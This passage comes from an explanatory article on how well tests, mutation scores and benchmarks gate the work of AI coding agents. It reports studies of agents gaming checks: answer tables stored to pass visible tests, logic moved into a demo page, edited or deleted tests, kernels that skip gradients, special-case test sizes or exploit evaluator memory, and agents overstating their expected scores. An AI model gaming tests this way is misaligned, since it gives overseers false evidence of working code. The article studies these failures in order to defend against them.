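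Every program from these versions passed its public tests in the first round, but many were still open to attack. The clearest case is a set of three reassembly programs by Kimi 2.6, against which 22 of the 25 attacks with a clear outcome succeeded. The programs put the pieces in order and joined them without checking for overlapping pieces, which an attacker can use to change the result. The public tests checked that good pieces produced the right data, but included no bad pieces that the program should drop.

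When Kimi also received a full security specification, its reassembly programs included the missing check, and only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded. Kimi's first reassembly programs were unusually weak. Without the full specification, the median model's reassembly, forwarding and firewall programs blocked every attack. The ordinary instructions for these three program types already listed the security properties they needed. For resolvers, the full specification lowered the median attack success rate from 26% to 15%.

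Two missing checks allowed most of the successful attacks on resolvers, and each shows a different weakness in the gate. One was a check that the specification required, a limit on how long a resolver may keep an answer. Programs from seven models did not reliably enforce it. The public tests checked that a resolver discards an expired answer but not that it shortens an expiry time that is too long, so code that broke the specification passed.

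The other missing check compares a reply more strictly with the original question. All 42 resolvers lacked it, but they had followed their specification, which did not ask for it. When Li and colleagues asked which checks a resolver needs, 13 of the 14 models that wrote the resolvers named this one, so a team can't assume that an agent will apply a precaution just because the model knows about it. Adding one paragraph to the specification reduced the success rate of the corresponding attack from 100% to 34%.

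Repairing code to pass tests may make it less secure, but the evidence is weak. Attacks on MiniMax 2.5's forwarding programs succeeded 42% of the time when the agent had public tests and 25% of the time when it had none. Li and colleagues produced three programs for each setting, and there are only four kinds of attack on these programs, so the difference is about two attacks and could easily be chance.

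### Cheating or failure to generalise

Zhao and colleagues inspected a sample of the programs and found that deliberate exploits like the table of stored answers were rare. Far more programs had isolated features or failed on unusual cases, which human programmers' code also does. Calling the whole gap "reward hacking" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the agents were usually gaming the tests.

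Unreliable code can produce a gap between visible and held-out pass rates even if the agent never saw a test. Suppose each feature in a program works 95% of the time, independently of the others. A visible test of one feature passes 95% of the time. A held-out test that needs five features passes only if all five work, which happens 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time, so the gap is 18 points. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar problem in training experiments, where many apparent hacks were honest but faulty attempts that weak tests had let through.

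This arithmetic does not explain the SQL database, because its features passed every test individually and failed only when combined. The agent may still have designed it badly. To find out whether the visible tests had any influence, researchers would have to give some agents the same specification without those tests. If those agents did equally badly on the held-out tests, access to the visible ones could not be the cause. Zhao and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

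In a smaller experiment, reported in *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild a table for web pages as a reusable library. A hidden suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour on a demo page. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the suite and see the names of the tests it had failed, but not their code.

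The six runs without the tests produced real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. Of the 12 runs with access to the tests, 11 used them and passed at least 221. In seven of those 11, however, the agent had put some or all of the tested behaviour directly into the demo page, and the library's own version was unused or did not exist. In one case the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed.

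Access to tests can change what an agent builds, at least on this one task. Ma and colleagues do not call this cheating, because the tests were fair and the table on the demo page worked. They do not call it reward hacking either, while Zhao and colleagues would count any gap as reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) takes a position in between, listing code written specially for visible tests as one kind of reward hacking and tampering with the test system as another. Under that definition, the table of stored answers is reward hacking and the SQL database probably is not.

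The size of the gap between visible and held-out scores gives some indication of its cause. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks that contained an optional shortcut. About 70% of the runs that AI judges considered honest still did worse on held-out data, but usually by very little. On the task that measured accuracy, the median gap was half a percentage point for runs judged honest and 25 points for runs judged to be cheating. However, the judges could see the held-out scores, so they may have decided that some agents cheated because the gap was large.

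Held-out tests can also be wrong. A reference solution that passes them shows that they can be passed, but not that the specification requires everything they check. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected version of a well-known coding benchmark, found tasks whose tests had rejected reasonable solutions. These false failures make the gap between visible and hidden test results look larger than it is.

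Most of the gap in *SpecBench* therefore looks like a failure to generalise. Whatever the cause, the gate has let faulty work through, but the cause matters when the team decides what to do next. A better model or a clearer specification may fix a badly designed database, but catching an agent that stores the answers requires tests it cannot see or a reviewer who reads the code.

### Newer models

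The models in *SpecBench* are no longer the strongest, and the gap between visible and hidden test results has almost disappeared on small, well-specified tasks. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services five times each, with ten precise requirements per service. All 15 programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests. In a pilot with 20 even smaller problems, the model failed the hidden tests once, because they required something the specification did not state. The strongest systems now fail fewer than 1% of the tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*.

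Models still do worse on hidden cases in larger, more open-ended work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, on 26 engineering tasks such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. The models had 4 to 18 hours for each task. On the 21 tasks that had scores for both visible and hidden cases, they averaged 18 points lower on the hidden ones.

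That figure is not directly comparable with the gaps in *SpecBench*, because the tasks award points for qualities such as speed, cost and accuracy, and some hidden cases deliberately differ from the visible ones. Cole and colleagues also rejected tasks that the best agents already did well, so their results do not represent typical engineering work. The results do show that the newest models can still produce work that looks better in development than it is.

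The agents overestimated how well they would score on the hidden tests by an average of 21 points, so an agent's own prediction can't replace those tests. The visible scores were still somewhat useful for comparing attempts. When an agent made eight attempts at a task, choosing the one with the best visible score gave about half the improvement of choosing the one with the best hidden score.

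## Tests written by the agents they check

Few projects have a hidden test suite like the one in *SpecBench*. More often the coding agent writes tests for its own code, and the pipeline treats a pass as evidence that the code is right. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 23% of commits by coding agents add or change test files, compared with 13% of other commits. But an agent that misreads a requirement can make the same mistake in both the code and the test.

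### A discount that starts one unit too late

Suppose a shop charges $10 per unit, or $9 per unit on orders of "100 units or more". The agent reads this as "more than 100" and writes:

```python
def price(units):
    if units > 100:
        return units * 9
    return units * 10
```

The agent then writes one test that expects 100 units to cost $1,000 and another that expects 101 units to cost $909. Both pass, and together they run every line of the function. But 100 units should cost $900. If someone later corrects `>` to `>=`, the test for 100 units will fail, making the correction look like a bug.

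Other tests of the same function would behave differently:

| Test | Faulty code | Corrected code | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units cost $900 | Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing |
| 100 units cost $1,000 | Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing |
| 150 units cost $1,350 | Passes | Passes | Weak |
| 50 units cost $450 | Fails | Fails | Invalid |

The names in the last column come from *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026). Only a fault-revealing test exposes the mistake, and even then the agent may decide that the test is wrong and change it.

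### Seeing the code makes the tests worse

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write tests for faulty solutions to small Python tasks. When a model wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, the tests detected about 14% of the faults. When it wrote them in a new conversation, seeing only the task description, they detected 25%. Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find.

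Tests written from both the description and the code detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone, so the models seem to rely on the code once they have it. Coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, did not reveal the problem, because it was above 95% for every model whether the tests were written in the same conversation as the faulty code or from the description alone.

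In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) found the same effect with real bugs in 318 Java methods. When models saw the buggy code, 3.8% of their tests enforced the bug and 3.0% revealed it. When they saw the corrected code, 0.5% enforced the bug and 8.5% revealed it. The models that revealed the most bugs when shown correct code also tended to write the most bug-enforcing tests when shown buggy code, so using a more capable model may not solve the problem.

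It helped somewhat to have the model describe what the method was meant to do, then write tests from that description without seeing the code. This raised the share of tests that revealed the bug from 3.0% to 4.5%. When the code stayed in the prompt with the description, the share rose only to 3.2%.

### Regression tests that protect a fault

A regression test records what a program does now, so that it will fail if a later change breaks that behaviour. If the program is already wrong, the test records the wrong behaviour. Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 145 changes that developers had merged into SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries. The experiment had four steps:

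1. A program planted small faults in and around the changed functions, one at a time. For example, it replaced one comparison with another.
2. The researchers kept the faults that the project's own tests missed, provided that a language model could write some test to catch them.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code from before the change, the faulty code from after it and the differences between them, but not the correct version. It wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make it pass.
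4. The researchers ran the test on the faulty code and on the correct code.

| Kind of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that expected the error.

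An ordinary test generator would do worse than the table suggests, because it keeps only tests that pass on the current code and so would discard every test that reveals a fault. Of the tests that passed on the faulty code, between 11% (Qiskit) and 29% (pandas) required the faulty behavior in order to pass. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that tools should report a failing test as a possible bug instead of repairing or deleting it.

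They also planted the same faults in later versions of each project and reran the fault-enforcing tests. By the last version, 83% to 91% of these tests still enforced their fault. The versions followed individual merged changes, not releases, and covered a median of four to nine months. The high rate is not very surprising, because nobody in the experiment fixed the faults or edited the tests. Almost all the other tests dropped out because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault.

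More worryingly, the developers' own tests rarely caught the faults later. They caught them in 36% of the surviving and rewritten cases in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

These rates may not hold for real bugs or stronger models, since the faults were artificial and one small model wrote all the tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen's figure of 3.8% is much lower, but their models wrote about 11 tests per method, many of which may never have exercised the bug. Haiku also worked without a specification, so it had to infer what the function should do mostly from the code.

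### Writing a whole test suite from a specification

An agent that works from a specification can't copy faults from the code, but it still has to think of the right tests. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the specifications of 165 open-source command-line programs, but not the programs themselves, and asked for a complete test suite for each. The median specification was about 5,600 words long.

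The benchmark scores each test suite on validity and mutation score. Validity is the share of its tests that pass on the real program. The mutation score is the share of deliberately faulty versions of the program, called mutants, that the valid tests catch. Each mutant breaks one requirement, and each program has 74 mutants on average.

Egashira and colleagues also had the agents build each program from its specification, and checked the result with the benchmark's reference tests:

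| Model | Mutation score | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by the agent's program | Cost per test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

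The better agents' tests were nearly all valid, but they left a lot unchecked. For example, ast-grep, a code search tool, lets the user name several files to search, and one mutant ignored the second file. Opus caught the mutant with a test that named two files, but Sol had tested the command with only one.

When Sol could also run the real program, 98.4% of its tests were valid, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Uncertainty about the specification therefore does not explain its low score. Suite size explains some of the difference between models, since Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain and Opus wrote 9% fewer. However, *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that better models write fewer, more precise tests when a task asks for particular missing ones.

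Combining test suites from different models did not help much. Opus, Sol and Gemini together caught 59% of all the mutants, compared with 54% for Opus alone.

Opus's mutation score of 55.5% may differ from the share of ordinary bugs it would catch. Egashira and colleagues made the mutants as narrow as they could, and 73% of them are each caught by exactly one reference test. Many real bugs break several things at once and are easier to notice. But real specifications are usually much less detailed than the study's. On 30 of the programs, Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when it had to work from the developers' own documentation.

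It is also unclear whether writing tests helps an agent produce better code. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions of four models to encourage or discourage new test files while the models tried to fix 500 reported issues. The number of issues each model solved changed by at most 13, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The agents' test files contained more statements that print values than statements that check them, so the agents seem to have used the files largely to see what the code was doing. The experiment did not measure whether these tests would catch later mistakes.

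### Failing on the old code and passing on the new

A team can also put gates on the tests themselves. A common one runs each new test on two versions of the code:

1. The pipeline keeps a copy of the code from before the change.
2. It runs the new test on the changed code, where the test must pass.
3. It runs the same test on the old code, where the test must fail.
4. If either result is wrong, the agent sees the output and revises the test.

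Suppose the shop had no discount before, so every unit cost $10. A test that expects 150 units to cost $1,350 fails on the old code and passes on the new, so the gate accepts it. A test that expects 50 units to cost $500 passes on both versions, so the gate rejects it because it does not check anything that changed. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a developer's version of the rule: "That test should fail if you revert the implementation."

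In *ADAPT*, Haratian, Akar and Tüzün (2026) built this check into a test-writing agent and tried it on 426 real changes to Python projects. With GPT-5-mini, the agent produced at least one test that passed the check for 89.9% of the changes. With GPT-4o, it did so for 62.0%, compared with 35.4% for an earlier tool, BLAST.

The gate does not catch a misreading that the agent repeats in both its code and its test. Suppose units cost $10 each and a 10% discount should apply to an order of 100, but the agent's code applies it only to orders above 100. A single test that expects 100 units to cost $1,000 and 101 units to cost $909 fails on the old code, where 101 units cost $1,010, and passes on the agent's faulty code, so the gate accepts it. The correct test, which expects 100 units to cost $900, fails on the agent's code. If no test passes on the new code, Haratian and colleagues' tool sends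 the agent a message that its expectations are probably wrong, which could lead the agent to replace a correct test with a faulty one.

Haratian and colleagues deliberately treat the new code as the specification, which is reasonable for protecting code that somebody has already checked. All 426 changes were accepted fixes, so the results do not show how the gate performs when the new code is faulty.

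A test can also fail on the old code for a trivial reason. If the old code has no `price` function, any test that calls it will fail, even one that never checks the answer. The system in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) therefore also examines why the test failed and what the change did. Other tests are too specific. *SWE-sweep* (2026) gives the example of a test that requires the exact wording of an error message introduced by one fix. An equally good fix with different wording would wrongly fail.

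When a bug is reported, an agent can write the test before anyone repairs the code. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a test-writing agent that must cite evidence for the result it expects and list the plausible interpretations it rejected. Having to compare, for example, "100 or more" with "more than 100" might make the agent notice its mistake, though it could still choose the wrong one.

### Planting faults to check the tests

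Mutation testing measures how thorough a test suite is. A tool makes many copies of the code, plants one small fault in each and runs the tests on every copy. The score is the share of faulty copies on which at least one test fails.

Suppose the discount code is correct and uses `>=`, and the suite has two tests, for 50 units ($500) and 150 units ($1,350):

| Planted fault | Effect | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
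| `>=` becomes `>` | 100 units cost $1,000 | No |
| `100` becomes `99` | 99 units cost $891 | No |
| `9` becomes `8` | 150 units cost $1,200 | Yes |
| `10` becomes `11` | 50 units cost $550 | Yes |
| `>=` becomes `<` | 50 units cost $450 | Yes |

The score is 3/5, or 60%, although the two tests run every line. Adding tests for 99 and 100 units would raise it to 100%.

Some planted changes don't alter the program's behaviour, so no test can catch them. For example, replacing `>= 100` with `> 99` makes no difference for whole numbers of units. Someone has to recognise such cases or accept a score below 100%. Simple rules can generate mutants using very few resources, but according to *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), the human effort of reviewing them often outweighs that advantage.

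Mutation testing also fails to catch the original misreading. If the code wrongly uses `>` and the agent's tests expect $1,000 for 100 units and $909 for 101, the same five kinds of change all make a test fail, so the suite scores 100%. One of those changes replaces `>` with `>=`, which corrects the code, yet the test that rejects the corrected code counts as a success.

This fits a 2026 review of the research, *LLM-Based Test Generation*, which concludes that mutation scores are more informative when the code is probably correct and less reliable as a guide to whether tests will find existing bugs. A good score shows that the tests would probably fail if the code's behaviour changed, but not that the behaviour is correct.

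Meta has used the method at scale. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system in which language models plant faults related to a particular concern and write tests to catch them. According to Charoosaei and colleagues, its evaluation measured how many planted faults the tests caught and whether engineers accepted the tests, so it did not show that fewer bugs reached users. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) sets a test-writing agent against a fault-planting agent and reports that the resulting tests found more real bugs than earlier tools did.

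### A tester that has not read the code

Separating the tester from the coder is the most direct defence against a shared misreading. Sion and April propose a process that begins like this:

1. A testing agent starts in a fresh conversation with the specification and the function's name and inputs. It does not see the code or the coding agent's reasoning.
2. It writes its tests, and the pipeline freezes them before the tester may look at the code.
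3. If the code fails, the coding agent receives an example, such as "100 units should cost $900 but cost $1,000". It does not receive the test itself, so it is harder to write code that only satisfies the test.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which the tester can run the compiled program but cannot read its source code. The coder receives written feedback and the names of the failed tests, and only the tester can approve the final version.

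This gate catches the discount fault if the tester reads "100 or more" correctly, but misses it if both agents misread the phrase. It also misses mistakes in the specification, such as the login rule that lets a stranger lock a customer out.

This gate has more evidence behind it than the others. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, tests written without seeing the code caught 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written with it. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services and found that a tester with a fresh context caught significantly more of them than the coding agent's own tests did. Using another company's model as the tester did not improve detection. The tester also found ambiguities in the specifications, but in rare cases its tests expected the wrong result.

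However, the researchers planted the faults in services that the coding agent had built correctly. The experiment therefore showed that a separate tester checks more behaviour, but it did not show that the tester catches the coding agent's misreadings.

Pradel (2025) describes another way to use a written statement of intent. His tool, Testora, generates tests that show how a change alters the program's behaviour, then compares those differences with the description of the change. It could flag a discount that wrongly applied to orders of 50 units. But it might miss the discount that starts too late, because 100 units cost $1,000 both before and after the change.

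### Locking the tests

Once someone has approved the tests, the pipeline can make the test files read-only or restore the approved copies before the final run. The agent then can't pass by deleting a test or changing the expected result, which critics accused the agents of doing in the Bun port.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measured how access to tests affects cheating, using tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Making the test files read-only stopped agents from editing them and did not noticeably reduce performance on ordinary tasks, but agents could still write code that treated the tested inputs as special cases. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but made agents do worse on ordinary tasks. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may cheat more or less often.

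Locking also protects faulty tests. If the approved suite expects 100 units to cost $1,000, an agent that corrects the discount will fail the gate. Since the agent can't edit the test, its easiest way to pass is to restore the bug. The pipeline must therefore let a person change locked tests.

It is better to find the mistake before locking the file. Charoosaei and colleagues advise reviewers to check expected values against the specification or the description of the change, not against what the code currently returns. Here, that means comparing the $1,000 in the test with the $900 that the requirement implies.

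## Performance benchmarks as gates

A test of what a program does usually has a clear answer, since 100 units either cost $900 or they don't. A speed benchmark produces a number that changes from run to run, and the pipeline needs a rule that turns it into a pass or a failure. A typical speed gate works like this:

1. The pipeline runs the benchmark several times on the current version of the code. The average is the baseline.
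2. It runs the benchmark as many times on the changed version, on the same machine. Alternating between the two versions helps, because a slow spell on the machine then affects both.
3. It blocks the change if the new average is slower than the baseline by more than a set threshold.

The right threshold and number of runs depend on the noise, which is how much the results vary when the code stays the same.

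### How many runs reveal a 3% slowdown

Suppose a login takes 100 milliseconds on average, and a change raises that to 103. Single runs have a standard deviation of 5%, so about two-thirds of them fall within 5 milliseconds of the average. If the gate runs each version once, the slower version will look faster about a third of the time.

Averaging more runs reduces the noise. Say the team wants to catch 80% of such slowdowns and wrongly block 5% of harmless changes. The number of runs needed for each version is

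n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × (5 / 3)² ≈ 34.4,

or 35 in practice. The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The fraction is the noise divided by the slowdown. With fewer runs, the team has to set a looser threshold to keep false alarms at 5%, and the gate then misses most 3% slowdowns:

| Runs of each version | Threshold | 3% slowdowns caught |
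|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 ms | 11% |
| 10 | 3.7 ms | 38% |
| 35 | 2.0 ms | 81% |
| 60 | 1.5 ms | 95% |

Because the fraction is squared, detecting a 1% slowdown would take about 310 runs of each version. Halving the noise would cut the 35 runs to 9, so a quieter machine can help more than extra runs. Measuring small differences, such as the 2% to 5% gains reported for Bun's Rust version, requires attention to both noise and the number of runs.

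The calculation assumes that noise is independent between runs, which is often untrue. The database company MongoDB found intermittent noise from its cloud provider and noise from how the compiler arranged the program in memory. Rerunning the same build does not average out the noise from memory layout.

### MongoDB's move away from a fixed threshold

MongoDB runs thousands of benchmarks, most of them every 2 or 24 hours. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company first had a person look through graphs of the results, then switched to a gate with a fixed threshold. The gate compared each result with the previous run, a run from a week earlier and the last stable release, and raised an alert if any difference exceeded 10%.

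Most benchmarks varied by less than 10% between runs, but some varied by 20% or more and repeatedly triggered alerts. Steadier benchmarks could slow down by several percent without reaching the threshold. Over five months the system created 2,393 tickets, and about one in 100 led to something useful.

MongoDB replaced the threshold with change point detection, which examines a benchmark's whole history. The method finds the point where the results before and after differ most, then shuffles the results many times. If the shuffled results often show an equally large difference, it treats the point as noise. Otherwise it records a change and searches each side for more. Over three months in 2019, the system flagged 178 versions of the code, 126 of which matched a ticket for a change that engineers considered worth tracking.

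However, the method needs several results after a change, so alerts typically arrived five or six days late. Daly and colleagues say it cannot judge a single new run, which makes it unsuitable as a gate before a merge. They suggest comparing a proposed change with recent stable results to catch large slowdowns immediately, and using the slower method for smaller ones.

Even specialists find some benchmark histories hard to read. In *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026) asked 14 specialists to mark suspicious changes in histories from MongoDB, Oracle and SAP. In a third of the tasks, the specialists were unsure or found it impossible to tell changes from noise. Five specialists reviewed each history. Together, the specialists marked 5,815 different points, but all five reviewers agreed on only 618. They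 saw only unlabelled graphs, and engineers who knew the code might have agreed more often.

Costa and colleagues also tested 12 automatic methods against these judgments, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The methods averaged 0.70 with default settings and reached 0.90 with the best settings for each history. Finding those settings requires knowing the judgments in advance. Without tuning, MongoDB's method was among the better ones, at 0.86.

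MongoDB's new system also reported changes that made the software faster, and some of them were bugs. In one case, the program had stopped running an important check. A gate that tests only for slowdowns would pass that change, and an agent optimizing only for speed may find many such shortcuts.

### Faster kernels that did not speed up training

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and kernels do most of the arithmetic in AI models. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study reprinted as an appendix to *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up kernels from a benchmark called KernelBench. The agents also worked on problems from ALE-Bench, which asks for programs that find good solutions to tasks such as scheduling and packing. As in *SpecBench* itself, the agent could see one score but not the other, more realistic one:

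| Tasks | Visible score | Hidden score | Visible gain without a hidden one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 GPU kernels | Speed of the kernel by itself | Training speed of a whole model that uses it | 73.8% |
| 10 ALE-Bench problems | Results on a few cases | Results on the full set of cases | 46.8% |

The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. Each had 100 steps per task, and at each step it changed the code, measured the visible score and chose which version to build on. The percentages cover all runs, including those that tested a self-critique step.

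Some of the kernels were useless for training. An agent could make a kernel faster by turning off the calculation of gradients, which a model needs to learn, or by making the kernel work only for the exact data sizes in the benchmark. It could also lower the numerical precision of the whole program. The visible score measured only the isolated kernel, so the requirement that the kernel also work in training may not have been clear to an agent.

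Other kernels may have been sound but had little effect on total training time. If a kernel takes up 2% of that time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%. With one run of each version and the 5% noise from the login example, a 1% gain would look like no gain 44% of the time. Zhao and colleagues count a kernel as reward hacking whenever the measured training speed fails to rise, with no margin for noise, so 73.8% probably overstates how many kernels were faulty. It is a more reasonable measure of how often the visible score was misleading, since a team that wants faster training gains little or nothing from either kind of kernel.

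As the agents kept working, the share of kernel tasks with a visible gain but no real one rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Part of this rise is expected, because a task can count as hacking only once the agent has achieved a visible gain, and more tasks reach that point over time. The study describes the figure as a share of tasks in one place and as a gap between two success rates in another, and does not explain why it ends below 73.8%.

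Picking the fastest of many attempts exaggerates the gain, even if the agent finds no shortcut. Suppose it writes 100 versions that are all equally fast and times each one once, with 5% noise. On average, the best will look more than 12% faster than it really is, compared with almost 8% for the best of 10. A pipeline can correct for this by timing the winning version again and using only the new result.

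### Asking the agent to criticise its own progress

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether a model could detect that it was exploiting the benchmark. At certain points the model was shown the history of its code changes and scores, and assessed whether it was making real progress. If it flagged possible reward hacking, its later instructions included a warning. This was weaker than a gate because the critique could not reject code.

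In three versions of the experiment the critique happened at random, after 10%, 15% or 20% of the steps. In a fourth it followed every new best visible score. The hacking rates, averaged over the three models, were:

| When the critique happened | GPU kernels | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
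| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Critique after each new best score worked well for kernels and badly for ALE-Bench. This may be because a kernel shortcut, such as turning off gradients, is visible in the code. On ALE-Bench, hacking means overfitting the program to a few cases, which a model may not be able to detect without trying other cases. That would explain why critique didn't help on ALE-Bench, but not why hacking increased.

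The results are also erratic. Criticising 15% of the steps helped with kernels while 10% and 20% did not, for no obvious reason. The study used only ten ALE-Bench problems, and Gemini's hacking rate on them without any critique was 43.3% ± 19.3 points. A lower hacking rate could also mean that the agent made fewer visible gains of any kind, and the study does not report how many real gains the agent made under each condition. A team would do better to measure training speed occasionally than to rely on this kind of critique.

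### Sakana AI's hundredfold speedups

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its processors. Sakana said the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard library for building AI models, but the evaluation had a fault.

According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user found that some of the kernels were bogus. Sakana then apologised in a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

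*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's creators at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common trick of this type. The evaluator runs a reference program, which leaves the right answer in memory. The new kernel calculates nothing, so when the evaluator reads its "output" from the same place, it finds the reference program's answer. The kernel passes the correctness check and is extremely fast.

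Sakana's researchers later published a revised system and a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They measured an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 times when they removed the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some individual kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

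In some of the flawed tasks, the agent did nothing wrong. One kind was to compute the average of a list of shares that always add up to 1. The average depends only on the length of the list, so a kernel can return the correct answer very quickly without reading the shares, which makes the task pointless.

### What kernel evaluations check now

One simple safeguard is to calculate the fastest time the hardware allows. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two matrices, each with 4,096 rows and columns. This takes about 137 billion operations, and Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most 990 trillion per second at the precision used, so the calculation needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. If a benchmark reports a shorter time, something is wrong. The lab also made many tasks larger, because some had taken only microseconds and the time needed to start a kernel had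 far exceeded the time it spent working.

The baseline needs checking too. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that an unfairly slow baseline had inflated the results more than cheating had. Under KernelBench's standard rules, kernels by GPT-5.5 were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. But those rules left off a PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication on recent Nvidia processors with little loss of accuracy. With that setting on and stricter tests of correctness, the average fell to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch.

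On tasks that chain several operations together, the fairer baseline alone reduced the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter tests then lowered it only to 0.85. The stricter tests mattered more on tasks with a single operation, where shortcuts were easier. ReLU, for example, replaces every negative number with zero. The standard test inputs contained no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for inputs of the test data's size and returned them unchanged. The benchmark recorded a 374-fold speedup.

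Zhang and colleagues catch this by also running each kernel on inputs they have made larger, made smaller or multiplied by −1. Two AI judges then read the 453 kernels that remained faster than PyTorch, and both flagged the same six. A manual review found that four were exploits the input tests had missed and two were legitimate optimisations. That count excludes any exploit that only one judge or neither flagged.

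Such a review can also be part of the scoring. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, applied one to Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 tasks, they took the fastest kernel that had passed the correctness tests. If the review found that this kernel gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, they moved on to the next fastest.

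Stricter checks need not make kernels much slower. *KernelArmor* (2026) adds a program to the agent's loop that tries to prove that a kernel uses memory safely and that its parallel threads do not interfere with one another. The agents produced a verified kernel in every run and kept 99% of the average speedup they achieved without the checks. As with the SSH program, a kernel that passes the proofs can still compute the wrong answer.

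### Comparing agents with expert designs

A kernel can pass all these checks and still be much slower than it could be. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' kernels with those that specialists wrote for widely used AI software. The benchmark has 26 tasks with 85 workloads. Agents get up to 350 turns per task and can test and time their code as they go.

The rules combine many of the safeguards above. The evaluator runs each kernel repeatedly on new inputs, checks whether it has changed data it should not have, and searches the code for calls to existing implementations. To reduce noise, it times calls in batches that last at least a second. A kernel must pass on every workload of a task before its speed counts.

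Each agent attempted the tasks with and without a written explanation of the expert's design, but never saw the expert's code. One task updates a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix five times. The expert's insight is to combine several updates using smaller square matrices, then apply the result to the large matrix in one step. The explanations also cover where to keep data and how to use the processor efficiently.

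A score of 1 matches the first correct kernel that Claude Fable 5 wrote without help, and a score of 2 means twice as fast:

| Code | Without expert designs | With expert designs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| Average of all five models | 1.46 | 1.95 |
| Experts' own kernels | 2.33 | – |

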